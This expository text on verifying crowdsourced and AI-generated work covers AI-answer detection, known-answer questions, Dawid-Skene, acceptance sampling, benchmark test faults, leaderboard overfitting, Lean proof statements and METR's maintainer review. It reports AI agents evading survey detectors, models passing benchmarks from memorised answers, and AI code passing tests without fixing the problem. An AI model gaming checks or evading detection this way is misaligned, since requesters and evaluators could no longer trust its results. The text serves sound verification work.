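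Requesters who look for AI help themselves often look for the wrong signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Among the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. But the participants flagged by Xu and Malkin were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six for the others. (With so few participants, that difference could be chance.)

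Software that judges the text does not reliably identify AI answers either. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested detectors on three surveys that people had answered before language models were common, along with answers that AI systems generated for the same surveys. Each detector's score was how often it ranked a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 50% is chance. When a model simply answered the questions, the best detectors scored 79% to 93%. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, most scores fell to between 50% and 65%.

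Wang and colleagues did better by comparing all of a respondent's answers with each other. The agents' answers varied less in length than people's, and the agents skipped fewer optional questions. In one survey, they typically filled in ten open fields, while people filled in two. A detector based on these differences scored 75% on average, but when set to flag no more than 5% of honest people, it caught only 28% of the agents.

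How much it matters that workers use machines to answer depends on what the requester needs. A survey of people's opinions is worthless if a machine gives the opinions. A requester who only wants to know which photographs show dogs can accept a machine's answers, provided that they are right and that the same machine's answer, submitted by three workers, is not counted as three independent answers. That requester does better to measure errors directly than to investigate which workers used a machine.

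### Known-answer questions

The requester measures each worker's errors by mixing in questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a worker gets ten such yes-or-no questions and passes with at least eight right. Someone who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 possible sets of ten guesses contain eight or more right answers. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time.

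Ten questions are less reliable at catching mediocre work. A worker who is right only 70% of the time still passes 38% of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, that chance falls to 24%, the guesser's falls to 0.6%, and the good worker's rises slightly to 96%. The extra questions cost money, though, because the requester pays for answers it already has.

The known answers must be right. If the requester has the wrong answer to one of the ten questions, the 90% worker passes only 79% of the time, and three times as many good workers fail. A requester can try each question on a few trusted people before using it, and should recheck any question that otherwise reliable workers keep getting "wrong". The questions also need to be as hard as the real work, because ten clear pictures of spaniels won't reveal which workers mistake wolves for dogs.

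Known-answer questions leak because the requester reuses them. If there are 50 of them and each worker sees ten at random, ten workers who compare notes will have seen about 89% of the set. One person with several accounts can also spot them, because an ordinary photograph goes to only three workers, while a known-answer photograph goes to hundreds and keeps reappearing. A worker who already knows five of the ten answers and guesses the rest needs only three correct guesses to pass, which happens half the time.

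The requester therefore has to retire each question after a limited number of uses and keep adding new ones. Staff can make these by carefully answering a few ordinary questions from every batch. Using questions on which all the workers agreed would take less effort but be less reliable, because the agreed answers include mistakes that the workers shared. Anyone who avoided such a mistake would then lose a point.

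AI systems present a different difficulty because they often answer correctly. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. A pass is still useful to a requester who wants correct answers, but it is no evidence that a person gave them.

People who use a language model for part of the work can be easier to catch than agents. Xu and Malkin asked participants a simple multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read. Current language models answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that the lower-scoring group asked a model to write their long answers, then clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

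The same survey asked whom participants would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, while only one of the other 153 participants did. Questions like this have no right answer but can still show that many answers came from the same source. Word of them can spread among workers, as with any other question, and a worker who has heard about this one can avoid naming a scientist.

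For yes-or-no work, the requester can look for a shared source by comparing workers' mistakes. Two independent workers who are each right 85% of the time will both get the same known-answer question wrong about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). If they instead paste answers from the same model, which is also right 85% of the time, they will both be wrong 15% of the time. Over 100 known-answer questions, that is about fifteen shared mistakes instead of two, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The requester can also ask a few popular models the same questions and see whether any workers make the models' mistakes.

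Some requesters test workers before giving them the real job. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only those who did it well. A few workers account for most of the AI help that Sehgal and colleagues observed, so excluding them early could remove much of it. In their data, leaving out the top 5% of users cut the rate from 1% to 0.4%, but the researchers identified those users from their ChatGPT histories, which an ordinary requester does not have.

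### Weighing workers by their errors: the Dawid-Skene method

Simple voting counts a careful worker's answer the same as a careless one's. Known-answer questions can show whose answers deserve more weight, but the requester often has few or none. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates the right answers and the workers' reliability together, using only the workers' answers.

It describes each worker by an error pattern instead of a single accuracy. For the photographs, the pattern consists of two numbers: how often the worker says "dog" when there is a dog, and how often when there isn't. This distinguishes a worker who misses small dogs from one who calls every furry animal a dog. The method then works as follows:

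1. Make a first estimate of every answer from the votes. If two of three workers said "dog", the photograph counts as two thirds likely to show one.
2. Treat these estimates as if they were true, and calculate each worker's error pattern from them. Also calculate what share of all the photographs seem to show a dog.
3. Estimate every answer again, now taking the error patterns into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

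For step 3, the computer works out how well each possible answer explains the votes:

score of an answer = share of items with that answer × the probability, for each worker in turn, of that worker's vote if the answer is true

It then divides each score by the total to get a probability.

Suppose Ann and Ben both say "dog" for 90% of the dogs and 60% of the other animals, while Cara says it for 95% of the dogs and 5% of the others. For one photograph, Ann and Ben vote "dog" and Cara votes "not a dog". If it is a dog, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405. If it isn't, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.342. Half of the photographs show dogs, so both cases start out equally likely, and the probability of a dog is 0.0405 / (0.0405 + 0.342), or about 11%. The method therefore labels the photograph "not a dog", against the majority vote, because Ann and Ben say "dog" for so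 many other animals that their votes are weak evidence of a dog.

The method needs a fair number of answers from each worker, because four photographs are too few to estimate an error pattern. It also makes three assumptions that Chai and colleagues find throughout the standard methods of this kind: the answers are independent, the set of possible answers is limited, and exactly one is true. Requesters therefore cannot apply it directly to open-ended work such as translation.

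If workers share a source, the method can make the problem worse than it would be under simple voting. Take five workers who are each right 85% of the time, three of whom paste every answer from the same model. Those three always form the majority, so the first estimate is the model's answers. Measured against that estimate, the three appear perfect. The two honest workers agree with the model only when both are right or both are wrong, so they appear to be right 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The next round therefore gives them less weight, and repeating the steps does not correct the error.

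The requester can prevent this by including some known-answer questions and holding those answers fixed from the start, so that the method measures all five workers against the truth. All five then score about 85% accuracy. The requester still has to compare their mistakes to see that three of the workers make the same ones, so their three votes should count as one.

### The library checks a sample of merges

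Sometimes the requester only needs to decide whether a whole delivery is good enough, not to judge every answer. Manufacturers and their customers have long done this by acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample and accept the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of faults.

In the invented example, a worker has delivered a program to the library, and the program's log lists about 9,600 merges. A librarian needs two minutes to check a merge by comparing the two original records. Checking every merge would take about 320 hours, so the library wants to check as few as it can while still being confident that at least 99% are correct.

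The calculation starts from a program that only just falls short, with 1% of its merges wrong. One random merge is correct with probability 0.99, so *n* random merges are all correct with probability 0.99ⁿ. The library wants such a program to pass no more than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. The smallest *n* that makes 0.99ⁿ no more than 0.05 is 299, so the program passes if the librarian checks 299 random merges and finds no error.

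This test protects the library well against false acceptance, but it also rejects many programs that meet the library's standard. A program with 99.5% of its merges correct makes half as many errors as the library allows, yet it gets through 299 merges without an error only 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹). Even a program that is 99.9% correct passes only 74% of the time.

The library can reject fewer sound programs by checking more merges and allowing some errors. Each plan in this table gives a program that is exactly 99% correct about a 5% chance of passing:

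| Merges checked | Errors allowed | Librarian's time | 99.5% correct program passes | 99.9% correct program passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 10 hours | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 16 hours | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 35 hours | 57% | 99.9% |

The library expects only a few programs and does not want to reject a good one, so it chooses to check 473 merges and allow one error. This takes six hours longer than the plan with the fewest checks, but it cuts the chance of rejecting a 99.9% correct program from 26% to 8%. If the library had dozens of good programs to choose from, the shorter plan might be enough.

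The library has to choose its plan before it looks at any merges. If it checks 299, finds an error and draws another 299 to try again, a program that is 99% correct gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to almost 10%.

If a random sample of *n* contains no errors, a quick version of the calculation gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. According to *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon told Retraction Watch that Prolific's agent check had not misidentified any of 124 surveys completed by people. That is a good result, but if those people were a random sample of Prolific's users, it is still compatible with the check wrongly accusing one honest person in 42.

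The sample must be random and drawn after delivery, so the library waits for the worker's finished log and then picks merges with a random number generator. If it checked the first 473 merges in the log, it might see only English titles and miss that the program confuses Arabic ones. If the worker knew in advance which merges the library would check, they could correct those by hand and leave the other 9,100 as they were. A sample of merges cannot show how many duplicates the program missed.

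The calculation also assumes that the librarian is always right, which matters because the test allows so few errors. If she marks one in every 200 correct merges as wrong, even a perfect program would pass the test of 299 merges only 22% of the time. If she instead overlooks half of the wrong merges, a program with 2% of its merges wrong would pass 5% of the time instead of about 0.2%.

So a second librarian, who does not know the first one's verdicts, checks every merge the first called wrong and a random sample of those the first called correct. The sample is needed because rechecking just the apparent errors could only help a program pass. When the two librarians disagree, they check the books on the shelf.

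## Checking by machine: tests, hidden data and formal proofs

A librarian who needs two minutes to check a merge has to work from a sample, but a computer can check thousands of answers in a second. Once a requester has written an automatic check, judging one more submission takes almost no extra work. However, a mistake in the check affects every submission, and it can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody looks at the individual verdicts.

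### What an automatic test establishes

An automatic test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A test for a sorting program might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. A program that passes has given the right result for that input on that computer, but it may still fail on an empty list or a list of a million numbers.

If the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use, the requester can put a limit on its error rate, as the library did with its merges. But programmers usually choose test inputs by hand to cover the cases they thought of, and the calculation does not apply to inputs chosen that way.

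Tests also miss any quality that nobody wrote a test for. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or too convoluted to maintain, which is one reason software projects reject some changes that pass.

Each test needs a correct result to compare against, and software engineers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Crashes are almost the only failures a computer can recognise without being told what a program is for. The requester can work out expected results by hand, take them from a reference solution, or test a general property, such as whether a sorted list has as many numbers as the original. Recording an existing program's output is quicker, but it copies the program's mistakes. *CrowdOracles*, by Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, gives the example of a calculator whose addition always returns 0. A tool that generates tests from the calculator's behaviour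 will produce one that requires 5 + 3 to equal 0.

### Writing the tests and running them

The requester writes at least one test for each requirement in the success criterion and notes beside each test which requirement it covers. If a test matches no requirement, the requester should either remove it or add the missing requirement to the published criterion. Tests based on a finished solution instead of the criterion also require that solution's accidental features, such as the names its author gave to parts of the program. If the tests need a particular name or file format, the requester has to publish it.

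Next, the requester tries the tests on good and bad solutions, as with the draft criterion. If the same person wrote the tests and the reference solution, a pass by that solution is weak evidence that the tests are correct. It is therefore worth paying a second programmer, who has seen only the published criterion, to write another solution. If this solution meets every stated requirement but fails a test, the test is too strict.

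Useful bad solutions include a program that does nothing, a program that returns memorised answers to the published examples, and a nearly complete program that lacks one requirement. The requester can also make many small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many the tests catch. Pastore and colleagues made 59 such altered versions of a standard software component. They used a tool to generate tests that aimed to run every branch of the code, but the tests exposed only 37 of the altered versions. Some of the other 22 changes may have been harmless, but tests can run a faulty line without revealing the fault.

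The requester then publishes some of the tests and hides the others. Published tests show workers the exact form of the input and output, and let them find misunderstandings early. Hidden tests use different inputs, so a program that only stores the published answers fails them.

Finally, the requester runs the tests on a computer that the worker does not control. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes typical precautions for testing AI systems on programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs each task in an isolated environment without network access. It removes the later history of the code, which contains the human solution, and grades the result with the project's own tests. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. A requester can run the tests several times on the reference solution to find any that sometimes fail correct work.

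### How often the tests are wrong

Some of the best evidence on faulty tests comes from coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI runs, takes its 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task gives an AI system a description of a real problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, but not the tests. To pass, the system's solution must satisfy tests that failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, along with others that check whether anything else has broken.

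Three engineers had already independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 of them became the benchmark. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10% of those 500 still had errors.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports more faults, found in a closer audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). The auditors chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

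In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of a Python feature. Its tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not specify. For one such task, the tests covered three problems that a programmer had originally fixed together, but the description mentioned only one.

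These are false rejections. The audit was unlikely to find much else, because o3 would probably have passed any task whose tests were too weak, and that task would not have been among the 138.

Some AI systems passed the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. The benchmark draws on public code, which developers also use to train their systems. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model used a setting that the tests required but the description left out, apparently because its training data included the project's release notes. Hiding a test does not help much if its contents have been on the internet for years. If the test is also too strict, it can favour a worker who remembers the answer over one who has written a good solution.

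OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

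This second audit did find tests that let incomplete work through. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. This fault is probably harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of a test that isn't there.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest the same difficulty. The pass rate of leading systems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passes 80% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from sound solutions that happened to match an unstated requirement, but a pass on a broken task is poor evidence of whether the solution is sound.

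The requester can find tests that reject sound work by reading failed submissions to see whether any meet the criterion, and tests that accept unsound work by reading the submissions that passed. Workers will complain when their sound work is rejected, but few will complain when their unsound work is accepted. A requester who responds only to complaints will therefore keep loosening the tests and never tighten them.

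### Asking a crowd to check the tests

Few requesters can afford six engineers for every test, so Pastore and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk workers instead. The researchers generated tests from programs with known faults, so some of the expected results were wrong. Workers compared each expected result with the program's documentation and chose one of four answers: it was right, it was wrong and they could correct it, it should not be in the test, or the documentation was not enough to decide.

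When anyone could take part, 38% of the answers were correct. These workers recognised 20% of the wrong results, less than the 25% expected from choosing at random among four answers. The researchers then admitted only workers who had scored at least 60 out of 100 on a short test of the same skill. Those workers were right 90% of the time on a simple, well-documented component and 69% of the time on harder cases from real software, though the 69% figure is based on only seven expected results.

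Much of the difference came from the documentation. One description of a table's starting size led workers to expect a capacity of 174 when the correct value was 3. When the documentation did not determine the answer, only 35% of workers said so, and the others chose an answer it did not support.

Voting helped only where the material was clear. The researchers accepted an answer if at least 60% of the workers agreed on it. With five workers, this gave the right verdict on 93% of the simple cases and the wrong one on 4%, with no decision on the rest. On the hard cases, it was right 52% of the time and wrong 33% of the time. Raising the number of workers from five to twenty improved this only to 57% right and 29% wrong, because many workers had misread the same sentence in the same way. The requester would do better to rewrite the sentence, because the people who write the solutions will also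 have to read it.

Answers also came in more slowly with the qualifying test. Tasks without the test received twenty answers in about four hours, while tasks with it took about four days to receive five.

### How repeated scoring wears out hidden data

A hidden test can be free of mistakes and still become less useful each time the requester reports a score from it. Suppose that 100 workers each submit a program that classifies items correctly 80% of the time, and the requester scores them all on the same 1,000 hidden items. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of

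√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the top-scoring program scores about 83%, even though it is no better than the other 99. If the success criterion is 82%, each program has about a 6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%.

The size of this lucky gain depends on the number of entries and the number of items. The table shows the average score of the best entry when every entry is really 80% accurate:

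| Entries | 1,000 hidden items | 10,000 hidden items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

Workers can gain more by using earlier scores to choose the next submission. Suppose a worker submits 1,000 sets of random answers to 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions. The worker keeps the sets that score above 50%, reverses every answer in the sets that score below it, and takes the majority answer to each question. After the reversals, each set agrees with the hidden answers about 51.3% of the time. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final answers score about 79% on the hidden questions, but 50% on any others. Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015).

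The most dependable remedy is a final set of items that the requester uses only once, as Netflix did with the second half of its withheld ratings. A program that reached 83% by luck will score 80% on new items on average. But if the requester scores all 100 programs on the final set and takes the best, the winner is again decided by luck. It is better to score only a few finalists. With three equally good programs, the best final score averages about 81%.

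Limiting submissions also helps. Cutting the number of entries from 100 to 10 lowers the lucky best score from 83.2% to 81.9%, a smaller gain than the requester would get from ten times as many items. A limit works much better against the coin flips, where cutting the number of sets from 1,000 to 100 would lower the combined score from 79% to about 60%.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder method, restricts what a worker can learn from each score. The requester publishes a worker's new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if it beats that worker's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise, the old score stays. With a step of one percentage point, a worker at 80% who submits a program that scores 80.7% still sees 80%, but one who submits a program that scores 82.3% sees 82%. This hides most of the small rises and falls that the coin-flip attack needs. A program can still gain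 a step or two by luck, so the requester also needs a final set.

Later studies suggest that this kind of overfitting, in which a solution suits the test items better than new ones, is less common in practice than the arithmetic might imply. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a data science competition site, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models that had done best on the old ones generally still did best. The researchers attributed the fall to slightly harder photographs rather than overuse of the old set.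 Entries in a real contest also tend to share many mistakes, so they offer fewer chances of a lucky score than the same number of independent entries would.

A good score is less reassuring if workers can try many entries in private and show only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The requester should therefore count every scored attempt, including unpublished ones.

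### What a formal proof establishes

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, but a proof can cover all of them. A theorem written in Lean can be about pure mathematics or about a program, such as the theorem that a sorting program returns a correctly sorted list for every input. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms (starting assumptions) it uses, and the requester does not have to trust the worker or understand the proof.

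The theorem may still differ from the one the requester meant, and Erdős Problem #124 is a clear example. It concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers of certain bases, using each power at most once. The bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, supply the powers 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 4, 16, 64, and 7, 49, 343. The problem asks whether such sums can produce every sufficiently large number, provided that the bases satisfy this condition:

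the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over all the bases *d* is at least 1

For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

The problem depends heavily on whether 1 counts as a power, since any base raised to the power zero is 1. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excluded it when they wrote about the problem in 1996. A later wording left out the exclusion, and the Lean statement followed that wording. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved the Lean statement.

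With the 1s included, the proof is short. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. The three 1s can add up to any number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this range to 6, the 4 to 10, the 7 to 17 and the 9 to 26. No gap appears as long as each new power is at most one more than the total of the powers before it. The condition on the bases guarantees this. When the next power is *x*, the earlier powers of each base *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so all the earlier powers together add up to at least *x* − 1.

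The first step of this argument needs the 1s. Without them, the bases 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, so a proof has to show that the gaps eventually stop. Some sets of bases also need an extra condition, because bases that are all even can never make an odd number. Lean had checked Aristotle's proof correctly, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, pointed out that the proof did not settle the 1996 problem.

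### What the requester still has to inspect

The requester first compares the formal statement with the original problem, one condition at a time, to check that it covers all the cases and assumes nothing that the original does not. An assumption that nothing can satisfy is especially dangerous, because any conclusion then follows. For example, any claim about every even prime number above 2 is true, because there are no such numbers.

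The requester also needs to check the definitions behind the statement, because some of Lean's conventions differ from what people learn at school. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0. A statement can therefore look right but mean something else in an extreme case. The requester can test a definition much as they would test a check, by asking for short proofs that it includes a few familiar examples and excludes some familiar non-examples.

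Finally, the requester should use Lean to print the list of axioms the proof depends on, working on their own computer from a fresh copy of the files. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms. The list will also include any axiom the worker has added to the proof, perhaps one that assumes the hard part of the theorem, and the placeholder that Lean allows for an unfinished proof, if the worker has used it.

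Supplying the formal statement before anyone starts work is even safer for the requester, because a worker then cannot choose an easier one, deliberately or not. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a project to write many of the Erdős problems in Lean, generally without their solutions. Problem #124 shows that an independent reader needs to check such statements too.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

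On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, so it is possible to compare results that a computer has checked with results that still depend on human readers. All ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released that August, had Lean proofs.

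OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean is good at catching this kind of mistake because it rejects any step that does not follow. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised another 14, some to repair proofs and others to clarify conditions.

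The seventeen changes among 722 manuscripts include only problems found within days, in work that few people can check, so the true error rate may be higher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof could have problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

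To check those results, a specialist has to follow the whole argument, which is sometimes impossible because of how it is written. One mathematician said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If a result has a Lean proof, the specialist can let the computer check the argument and concentrate on the statement, the definitions and the axioms. That is usually much less to read, although advanced subjects can need long chains of definitions.

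Somebody still has to read the formal statements to check that they match the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written four days after the release, reports that nobody had yet confirmed this. It also reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A proof of a special case can also pass Lean's check, so a requester who had offered a reward for the full problem would need to know which of the two had been proved.

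An earlier OpenAI result had another mismatch. In September the company published a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean checked only one of them. A requester who needs the explanation as well as the theorem needs someone to check the paper separately.

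### The library tests for missed duplicates

To measure how many duplicates a program missed, the invented library needs a list of true duplicate pairs that the workers have not seen.

To make the hidden test set, a librarian picks records at random and searches the whole catalogue for duplicates of each. Matching records by ISBN, the identifying number on most modern books, would be quicker, but any reasonable program would find those pairs and might still miss old books with no number and a misspelled title. Going by the library's earlier estimate of 10,000 pairs, about one record in ten has a duplicate. Each search takes three minutes, so finding each pair takes about half an hour.

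The calculation is the same as for wrong merges. In each plan below, a program that finds exactly 95% of duplicates has about a 5% chance of passing:

| Known pairs | Misses allowed | Librarian's time | Program that finds 98% passes | Program that finds 99% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30 hours | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 47 hours | 44% | 76% |
| 208 | 5 | 104 hours | 76% | 98% |

The library chooses 208 pairs. Choosing them takes a lot of work, but the librarians can test every program with the same list, whereas they have to draw and check a new sample of merges for each program.

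If the librarian overlooked difficult duplicates, the list will make the programs' scores too high, because programs are likely to miss the same ones. A second librarian therefore repeats 200 of the searches, looking by author and date instead of title. If she finds pairs that her colleague missed, the library has to search the remaining records again before it uses the list.

It then tries out the check. A made-up log that contains all 208 pairs passes. A simple program that merges only records with the same ISBN finds 150 of them and fails.

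Suppose workers submit 20 programs, each of which finds exactly 95% of duplicates. If the library tested them all on the hidden list, and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. So the library first scores the programs on duplicates that staff merged by hand in earlier years, which it also gave the workers for practice. It then tests only the best two on the hidden list, which cuts the chance to about 10%.

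The library runs both programs on its own copy of the full catalogue, on a computer with no internet connection. It keeps the list of known pairs on a different machine and compares it with each program's log afterwards. The workers learn how many pairs their programs missed, but not which ones, because the library may want to use the list again.

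## Judging work that no automatic test can settle

The library can count how many known duplicates a program found, but it has no automatic test for whether another programmer could understand the program well enough to maintain it. A company that commissions a logo or an animation cannot automatically test most of what it is paying for. These requesters need people to judge the work, but people miss faults, disagree with each other and sometimes reject good work.

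### When the tests pass and the maintainers refuse

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of automatic tests and human reviewers. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI had audited. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 code changes that five AI systems had written for 95 tasks.

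The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They accepted each change or asked for corrections, and gave their reasons. METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged into their code. It also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the AI systems to write any, though a real contributor would have had to.

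Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge. Averaged over the five systems, the share of tasks with an acceptable change was about 24 percentage points lower than the share with a change that passed the tests. Both figures allow for inconsistency among the reviewers.

The mildest reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. Other changes fixed the problem but broke something else, and some passed every test without fixing the problem at all. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the newer model passed the tests on more tasks and then failed only on code quality. That is still progress for a requester, because a worker can usually tidy up working code in an hour, while code that doesn't solve the problem may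 have to be rewritten from scratch.

METR also looked for good work that the tests had rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI found many more tests that were too strict in its audit, but it had chosen tasks that a model kept failing.

The AI systems had one attempt each and could not respond to comments the way a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of acceptable work. It expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current systems may do better. The maintainers reviewed the changes without the automatic checks they normally run. They were still better placed to judge the work than METR was when it reviewed the code for its *Research Update*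 (2025), a smaller comparison on 18 tasks.

### Correcting for reviewers who reject good work

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, even though their projects had already merged them. METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides every other score by it, so an AI system with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Without this adjustment, the average gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points instead of 24. These two figures imply that the AI changes passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and the maintainers accepted them on about 23%, or 34% with the adjustment.

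Dividing by 0.68 is correct only if reviewers never accept bad work. If they sometimes do, the requester needs a fuller formula. As before, *g* is the share of submissions that are good, and *s* and *b* are the fractions of good and bad ones that pass. If *a* is the share of all submissions that the reviewers accept, then

*g* = (*a* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.34, *s* = 0.68 and *b* = 0, this gives METR's 50%. If the reviewers accept 10% of bad work (*b* = 0.1), the result falls to 41%. METR had no known-bad changes among its controls, so it could not measure *b*.

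The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could be adjusted to anything from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some of the rejections may also have been fair, if a project had raised its standards after merging the change. On the other hand, METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would presumably have made them more willing to accept those.

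The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. The human changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. So the maintainers mostly agreed that this work was nearly finished, but differed over whether the remaining details justified sending it back. When METR counted any change above 80% as a success, the AI systems still scored only about half as well as they had on the tests, so strictness about small details can't explain most of the gap.

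### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Programmers can use automatic tests, but most of the 240 freelance projects collected in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) have none. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and audio editing, and most came from freelancers on the job platform Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

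An AI system receives the brief and the files. A judge then compares its work with the professional's, writes down a justification and chooses one of three grades:

1. The work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's does, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
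3. The work meets the standard for grade 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

Grades 2 and 3 count as success. Judges must imagine a reasonable client, so that they don't mark work down merely because they would have preferred another colour. Three judges grade each piece independently, and the majority decides. They took 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20. Judging can be this quick because one serious fault is enough to fail a piece, such as an empty file or an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes.

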